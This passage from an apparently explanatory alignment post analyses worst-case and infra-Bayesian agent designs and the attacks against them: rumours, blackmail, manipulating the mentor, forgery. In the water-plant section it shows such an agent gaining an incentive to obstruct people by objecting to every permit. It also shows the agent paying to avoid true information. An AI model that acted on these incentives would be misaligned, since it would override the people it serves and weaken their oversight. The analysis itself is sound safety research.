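Now the agent finds a plan that would reduce the world's value to 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the failed condition. The plan's average value is about 1, so an averaging agent rejects it. The plan raises the worst case only from 0 to 0.000001, but that is enough for the maximin agent to accept it and destroy 99 percent of the world's value.

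The post argues from cases like this that if designers have good reason to think a minimum will prevent some harm, they can work out how bad the harm would be and what they would give up to avoid it, then include that in the average. The average will then give the same protection and can also weigh it against other goals. For this to work, the designers must list every variable that matters and know whether each is necessary or merely valuable. Errors in the exact numbers matter much less. The post allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences, but concludes that averaging is probably safer overall.

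A commenter on the post replies that the unknown facts might not be random. Suppose an opponent has hidden a landmine on one of two roads, and the mine goes off half the time when driven over. An averaging driver who thinks the roads equally risky may as well always take the first. If the opponent expects this and mines the first road, the chance of an explosion is one half. A driver who plans for the worst case will choose a road at random, which reduces the chance to one quarter wherever the mine is. An averaging driver could reach the same answer by working out how a clever opponent would place the mine, but that is also a search for the worst case.

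## Can the worst-case rule be exploited or backfire?

An opponent who knows that a driver plans for the worst can keep the driver off a road just by spreading a credible rumour that it is mined. Cohen and Hutter remark that their formula makes the agent look as if it believes there is an adversary in its environment. A real adversary can exploit this behaviour. The numerical examples below are worked out from the definitions of each design and are not results from the literature.

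### Raising an alarm

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent must sign a ten-year contract today. The old supplier is worth 0.6. A new supplier is worth 0.9 if its goods are sound and 0 if they are contaminated, and the agent gives contamination a weight of 0.04. With β at 0.95, the plausible set contains only the hypothesis that the goods are sound, so the agent chooses the new supplier.

A rival then spreads a rumour that the agent considers 1.5 times as likely if the goods are contaminated as if they are sound:

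| | Before the rumour | After the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of contamination | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Expected value of the new supplier | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| Pessimistic value of the new supplier | 0.9 | 0 |

The pessimistic agent switches to the old supplier, although the expected value of the new one has hardly changed. It would have switched even if the rumour were only 1.27 times as likely with contamination as without it. An expected-utility agent would switch only if the weight it gives to contamination rose above one third, which would take evidence more than 12 times as likely with contamination.

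False alarms can also happen when nobody is lying. If the goods are sound, the martingale inequality behind the precedent theorem limits the chance that the evidence ever favours contamination by a factor of c to 1/c. This limit is about 8 percent for a factor of 12 but 79 percent for a factor of 1.27, so it gives the pessimistic agent very little protection.

Greater pessimism makes an alarm easier to raise. With β at 0.999999995, a hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a trillion is sure to be in the set after 13 observations that are each twice as likely if it is true. Its weight is then only about 8 in a billion, which an expected-utility agent would ignore in almost any decision.

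The agent can protect itself by modelling the source of its evidence. If it knows that the rival would spread the rumour whether or not the goods were contaminated, the rumour doesn't change any weights. The attack therefore works only if the agent's hypotheses are wrong about the rival.

Other worst-case designs have the same weakness. A worst-case monitor vetoes an action if even one sufficiently alarming hypothesis counts as plausible. The pessimistic imitator asks its mentor more often if someone makes its models disagree.

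An agent that judges each plan by the lowest score anyone gives it gives people a reason to exaggerate their objections. Suppose nine people score plan a at 0.8 and plan b at 0.3, while a tenth scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. The agent chooses a, whose lowest score is 0.4. If the tenth person claims that a is worth only 0.25, the agent switches to b. An agent that averaged the ten scores would switch only if the tenth person scored a below −3.8. Designers could limit the effect by putting everyone's scores on a fixed scale or by inferring values from behaviour, but people can also change their behaviour to influence the agent.

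### How a prior reduces the effect

An infra-Bayesian agent can give each supplier hypothesis its own set and average the worst cases. The rumour then lowers the new supplier's score only from 0.864 to 0.847. To change the agent's choice, the rival would need evidence as strong as it would need to sway an expected-utility agent. If the designer instead puts both hypotheses into one set, the agent refuses the new supplier even without the rumour.

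Readers of Kosoy and Appel's work raised more extreme versions of this worry. One suggested that a worst-case agent might burn all the energy it could find, in case a perfectly hostile superintelligence was hiding nearby and needed that energy to do harm. Another imagined a laboratory analysing data from a poorly understood particle on an insecure computer. The agent might assume that the data had turned the computer into a hostile superintelligence, and blow up the laboratory.

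Kosoy and Appel rely on the prior here too. Suppose burning the energy is worth 0.2 in a normal world and 0.3 in the hostile one, while acting normally is worth 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one. An agent that puts both worlds in one set burns the energy, because the worst case is 0.2 if it does and 0 if it acts normally. An agent that averages over the two worlds acts normally unless it thinks the hostile one is more than 73 percent likely. The averaging agent could also act normally at first and start burning energy only if things went wrong.

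### Threats

Someone can also threaten the agent to make a dire outcome look plausible. Suppose paying a blackmailer leaves the agent with 0.7, while refusing leaves it with 0.8 if the threat is a bluff and 0 if it is real. An expected-utility agent pays only if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 12.5 percent. A pessimistic agent with β set to 0.99 pays even if that chance is 1 percent.

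Adding the danger of further blackmail to the set of hypotheses doesn't make the agent more willing to refuse. If payment leads to ruinous new demands under one plausible hypothesis, paying and refusing both have a worst case near zero, and the agent may defer to its mentor.

An infra-Bayesian agent can do better if the blackmailer threatens only agents that it predicts will pay. If the agent's policy is to refuse, any threat it receives contradicts the blackmailer's prediction, and the Nirvana trick removes that case from the minimum. Refusing then guarantees 0.8, while paying guarantees 0.7, so the agent refuses. This argument fails if the blackmailer threatens everyone and carries out its threats regardless of its predictions.

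### Controlling the agent through its mentor

An alarm also makes Cohen and Hutter's agent more likely to defer. The table assumes that the mentor would certainly choose the new supplier and that the agent draws its noise Z uniformly between 0 and 2.

| Most alarming hypothesis in the set | Best pessimistic value | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| New supplier's goods are contaminated | 0.6 | 0.14 |
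| Both suppliers' goods are contaminated | 0 | 1 |

Someone with influence over the mentor could control the decision by raising an alarm about every available option, which forces the agent to defer, and then persuading the mentor to do what they want.

The precedent theorem doesn't prevent this, because it restrains the agent and not the mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might trust a mentor not to wander into a complicated failure because it is complicated. This is reasonable for accidents, but it doesn't cover a mentor whom someone is leading towards the failure step by step.

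A single deception can also have lasting effects. If a fraudster persuades the mentor to pay an unverified account and rewards continue as usual, the payment sets a precedent. As with the earlier car crash, that precedent weakens the protection against the agent making such payments itself.

The performance results still hold with a gullible mentor, because a mentor's policy can depend on everything that has happened, including a fraudster's messages. But matching a gullible mentor may not earn the agent much reward. The chance that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to zero in any environment the agent's hypotheses include, even one that contains an attacker, but neither result limits how much damage the attacker can do in the meantime.

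Kosoy's delegating agent depends even more on an honest, well-informed advisor, because it treats every action the advisor takes as proof that the action is safe in that state. If someone tricks the advisor into one harmful action, the agent will discard the true hypothesis, because under that hypothesis the advisor would never have taken it.

Deferring to a mentor can also correct false alarms. If the hospital bought supplies every day instead of signing one contract, the mentor would sooner or later try the new supplier. Uncontaminated deliveries would then lower the weight the agent gives to the contamination hypothesis until it dropped out of the set of hypotheses the agent considers. This works only if the mentor doesn't believe the rumour.

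### Preventing other people from changing things

Cohen and Hutter write that conservative agents are "reluctant to make unprecedented things happen". But their definitions also give the agent a reason to stop other people from causing them. An event E can be another person's action, because the histories that define E include everything the agent observes. Under μ_E, the hypothesis from the proof of the precedent theorem, reward ends once E has happened, whoever caused it.

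Suppose the agent runs a water plant and E is the first time anyone in the district drills a deep well. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that someone will do so. The agent can object to every drilling permit, as the plant's managers have often done before. This lowers the chance to 0.1 percent but takes up time, which reduces the agent's reward per step from 0.80 to 0.75. If the chance of E per step is q and the reward per step is r, the value under μ_E is

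(1 − γ) · r / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the values are:

| | True model | μ_E | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Object to every permit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The pessimistic agent objects to every permit as long as μ_E is in its set, even if the well would be harmless. An expected-utility agent would object only if it gave μ_E a weight above about 15 percent. In the earlier worked example of the theorem, μ_E had a weight of about one in two million.

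The result that Cohen and Hutter call "Change is useless" doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the incentive to cause E.

The theorem limits how the agent can prevent E. If nobody at the plant has ever sabotaged a drilling rig, sabotage is also unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to try it. That leaves means that have a precedent, such as objections, delays and warnings. These can still be effective, and an agent that never tires could use them more persistently than a person would. The theorem also covers an unprecedented number of objections, but its protection is weaker there because a program that recognises that event needs a longer description.

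The incentive can also disappear if the agent expects reward to end sooner for a reason it can't affect. Suppose its set includes a hypothesis under which reward ends after ten more steps whatever anyone does. In the worst case, leaving people alone is then worth 0.076 and objecting is worth 0.072, so the agent leaves them alone. An extremely pessimistic agent will have many such hypotheses, because reaching any given step is unprecedented. It may therefore neglect all long-term plans, good and bad. If people drill the well and rewards continue, the agent discards μ_E, which then gives it no further reason to object to wells.

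Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent seems to have a similar incentive. After E happens, it expects a very low value until good rewards prove otherwise, so it has reason to avoid situations where other people are likely to cause E.

A commenter on Appel's infrafunctions sees the same problem in agents that take the worst case over values. If the infrafunction scores whole histories, the commenter argues, the agent has an incentive to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar conditions, because the utility functions in its set disagree more there and the lowest score falls. An infrafunction that scores only the agent's policies doesn't create this incentive, except where stopping people would itself be unusual behaviour for the agent.

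The commenter doubts that designers can avoid the problem. Designers need to score whole histories so that the agent takes responsibility for what its creations do, but a score that includes the consequences of other systems' actions will readily include those of people's actions too.

Designers could try to separate the two by including a copy with a bad ending only for events that the agent's own actions complete. In the water example, the agent would then have no reason to care whether anyone else drilled a well. But the designers would have to choose the copies by hand, because a set that contains every hypothesis within a limit on time and memory also contains the copies in which reward ends no matter who caused E.

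### Refusing to learn

Information can make a worst-case agent worse off. Suppose H is the event that a fair coin lands heads, and G is an unrelated event whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if H occurs. Since the chance of H is 1/2 whatever p is, the bet's expected gain is 0.1, so the agent buys it.

Now suppose that before it decides, the agent learns whether H and G match, meaning that both happen or neither does. The chance of a match is

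½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

so learning that they match says nothing about p. But Bayes' rule gives

P(H given a match) = ½p / ½ = p

P(H given no match) = ½(1 − p) / ½ = 1 − p

Whatever the agent learns, H now has a chance of anything from 0 to 1:

| What the agent learns | Chance of H | Worst expected gain from the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.1 | Buy |
| H and G match | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | Decline |
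| H and G don't match | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | Decline |

An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning the fact. Someone could also make it give up a good bet just by telling it something true. This can happen even if the agent isn't completely ignorant about G. If it knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, its worst expected gain after learning the fact is −0.1, so it still declines the bet.

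A Bayesian never expects to lose from free information. If its estimate of p is 0.5, it buys the bet whatever it learns. If its estimate is 0.3, it buys only when H and G don't match, for an expected gain of ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15, more than the 0.1 it would expect without looking.

Dilation occurs when evidence widens the range of probabilities whichever way it turns out. In his 2018 survey, Hill cites Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) and later work by Joyce on dilation arguments. He relates these arguments to a broader dispute about choices over time, which he describes as the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics.

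Hill reports that Hammond, Elga, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein used arguments of this broader kind against every departure from Bayesianism. Others, including Seidenfeld, used them to argue for a different departure. Maximin ranks every pair of options but violates the sure-thing principle. The unanimity rule, which Hill also describes, satisfies the principle but leaves some pairs unranked, because it prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set agrees. In the coin example, an agent using this rule prefers the bet before it learns anything. Afterwards it has no preference either way, so it can keep to its plan, but the rule alone doesn't ensure that it will.

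Hill also notes that even if the arguments about dynamic problems are correct, designers would still have to weigh those problems against the benefits of responding to how much evidence there is. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler claimed that the benefits are greater.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can also suffer from dilation. Suppose its set includes one hypothesis under which G always happens and another under which G never does. Both give a match a probability of 1/2, so learning the answer doesn't rule out either. Under their mathematical definition, the agent wouldn't pay to avoid the information, because it evaluates each policy as if it will follow that policy forever. It plans to learn the answer and then buy the bet, but at the next step it recalculates and declines. An agent using their planning algorithm, which takes a new minimum at each future step, would foresee that it would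 decline and avoid the information. The problem fades as the agent learns how often G happens, provided it gets enough chances to observe G.

### Soares's objections

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued against maximin as a rule for ideal agents. One reader of his posts described a problem much like the one above. A coin's chance of heads is unknown but between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another has the same terms for tails. A maximin agent refuses either bet on its own, because in the worst case it would lose 6 cents on average. If a separate fair coin decides which bet the agent will get, the average gain is 5 cents whatever the first coin's bias, so the agent agrees in advance to take it. But once the agent sees which bet the fair coin chose, it refuses. It would therefore rather not see the fair coin, or would rewrite itself so that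 it no longer refused.

A second reader replied that the fault lay in how the agent updates, not in maximin. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would take the bet. The first reader objected that such an agent would just behave like a Bayesian. It does in this example, but the second reader pointed out that it would still refuse if it could work out that it would only face one of the two bets.

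Soares's example has two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The agent must choose a drawer without knowing which box it faces. Drawer B holds $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Drawer A in the first box is a gamble that loses $1,000 99 percent of the time but gains slightly more than $2 on average. For example, a 1 percent chance of winning $99,300 would make the average $3. The first box is worse for either drawer, so a maximin agent plans for that box and chooses drawer A.

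Soares concludes that maximin doesn't make an agent cautious, because it guards against one kind of uncertainty and leaves the agent as willing as any Bayesian to gamble on the rest. He argues that a designer who wants the agent to avoid ruinous gambles should choose a utility function that penalizes ruin more heavily.

Most worst-case agents for alignment average over outcomes within each hypothesis, so they can still prefer a gamble that usually leaves nothing if the prize is large enough. This objection has less force against Cohen and Hutter's agent, whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1. A gamble that leaves nothing 99 percent of the time is worth at most 0.01 to that agent, so no prize could make it better than a safe option worth more than 0.01.

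His second complaint is that the division between ordinary and Knightian uncertainty is arbitrary. Suppose a tennis match is over and one player was certain to win, but a maximin agent has no idea which. If the agent treats this as Knightian uncertainty, it will refuse to bet on either player, even at a billion to one. It would accept if it could choose the player by tossing a coin, since that gives it an even chance of being right. But if it recalculated after the toss, it would refuse again.

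A reader suggested a less arbitrary way to separate Knightian uncertainty from the rest of an agent's uncertainty. An agent with limited computing power may be able to prove that an option's expected utility lies between two numbers but not calculate it exactly. The gap between the two numbers would then be the Knightian part. The reader doubted that this explained most people's dislike of ambiguity.

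Soares also argues that a maximin agent fails to recognize when the world is not hostile. A Bayesian becomes defensive when the evidence suggests an adversary and relaxes when it doesn't, but a maximin agent stays defensive about its Knightian uncertainty no matter how well things go. Cohen and Hutter's agent partly avoids this problem because it drops hypotheses that predict badly. An infra-Bayesian agent can address it by also giving weight to a hypothesis that limits how hostile the world can be.

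Soares granted that maximin might be a useful rule of thumb for people, because they are overconfident and tend to gamble with things like money, where each extra unit matters less the more they have. Designers could make a similar case for using it in agents whose priors they don't trust. Soares's main argument is about ideal reasoners, who don't have that problem.

### The infra-Bayesian answer and its price

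The infra-Bayesian update records, for each model, what the agent would have earned if the evidence had been different, which removes the incentive to avoid information. In the coin example, suppose the agent starts with 0.4 and can either keep it or spend it on the bet and end with 1 or 0. If the agent buys the bet regardless of what it learns, its expected payoff is 0.5 for every value of p, compared with 0.4 for keeping the money.

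Suppose the agent learns that H and G match. If it had planned to buy the bet in the other case as well, that case contributes an offset of ½(1 − p). Buying now scores

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

and keeping the money scores

½ × 0.4 + ½(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.5p

which can be as low as 0.2. The agent therefore buys, as planned, and has no reason to pay for ignorance.

But its choice now depends on what it would have done in a case that didn't occur. If it had planned to keep its money when H and G didn't match, the offset would be 0.2 for every p. Buying would then have a worst value of 0.2 and keeping the money would be worth 0.4, so it would keep the money. The agent has the same evidence and options in both versions. In the first version it also buys a bet that, as far as it now knows, might be certain to lose.

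The offsets also tie the agent's beliefs to its goals. Hill noticed a related difficulty before Kosoy and Appel published their theory. A set of distributions can reflect a person's caution as well as their evidence, so any theory of how the set should change has to account for that caution. He found that work on updating had not yet done so.

One reader of Kosoy and Appel questioned whether an agent with limited resources needs to be fully consistent over time. The strongest arguments for consistency describe someone who repeatedly returns an agent to nearly the same situation to drain its money, but an agent whose understanding of the world keeps changing may never return to the same situation. Kosoy and Appel gave different answers. One saw no reason to weaken a requirement that their theory already meets, but expected that practical programs might use simpler update rules and lose some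 utility. The other said that they were looking for weaker versions and that such a version would be extremely interesting.

### Dangers outside the set

A worst-case agent is protected only from dangers in the set of hypotheses it minimises over. As a reader of Kosoy and Appel put it, an agent whose hypotheses leave out some possibilities knows neither the worst case nor the average. Someone can therefore exploit the agent by removing a real danger from the set or by using one that was never in it.

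Suppose the hospital's new supplier is selling contaminated goods and forging safety certificates. The agent starts with a weight of 0.7 on the goods being sound and 0.3 on contamination. It believes a supplier with sound goods always gets a certificate, while one with contaminated goods gets each certificate only 10 percent of the time. The table shows the agent's total weight on contamination if it has never considered forgery, and if it gives forgery 0.01 of the original 0.3.

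| Forged certificates | Forgery not considered | Forgery considered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.000000004 | 0.014 |

If the agent hasn't considered forgery, the supplier can overcome any pessimism level β below 1 by sending enough certificates. Two are enough when β is 0.99, and eight are enough when β is 0.999999995. If the agent has considered forgery, no number of certificates can bring the weight of contamination below 0.014, so an agent with β at 0.99 will always refuse to sign.

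Cohen and Hutter prove a limit on how far the agent's weight on the true hypothesis is likely to fall, but it helps here only if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment, including the forger.

Soares recommends that a Bayesian with limited imagination set aside some probability for things it hasn't thought of. This is harder for a worst-case agent, because a hypothesis that allows anything would make every option tie at 0, as the earthquake did at the water plant.

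An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be more selective, for example by leaving open what this supplier's certificates mean while still treating the old supplier as reliable. It would cover forgery, bribery and other frauds that the designer had not thought of, and no number of certificates would count against it. But an infra-Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, which protects it from false alarms but also weakens its response to real threats. With a weight of 0.014 on this hypothesis, the new supplier still scores about 0.89 against 0.6 for the old one, and the agent signs with the forger. It would refuse only if the hypothesis had a weight of more than one third.
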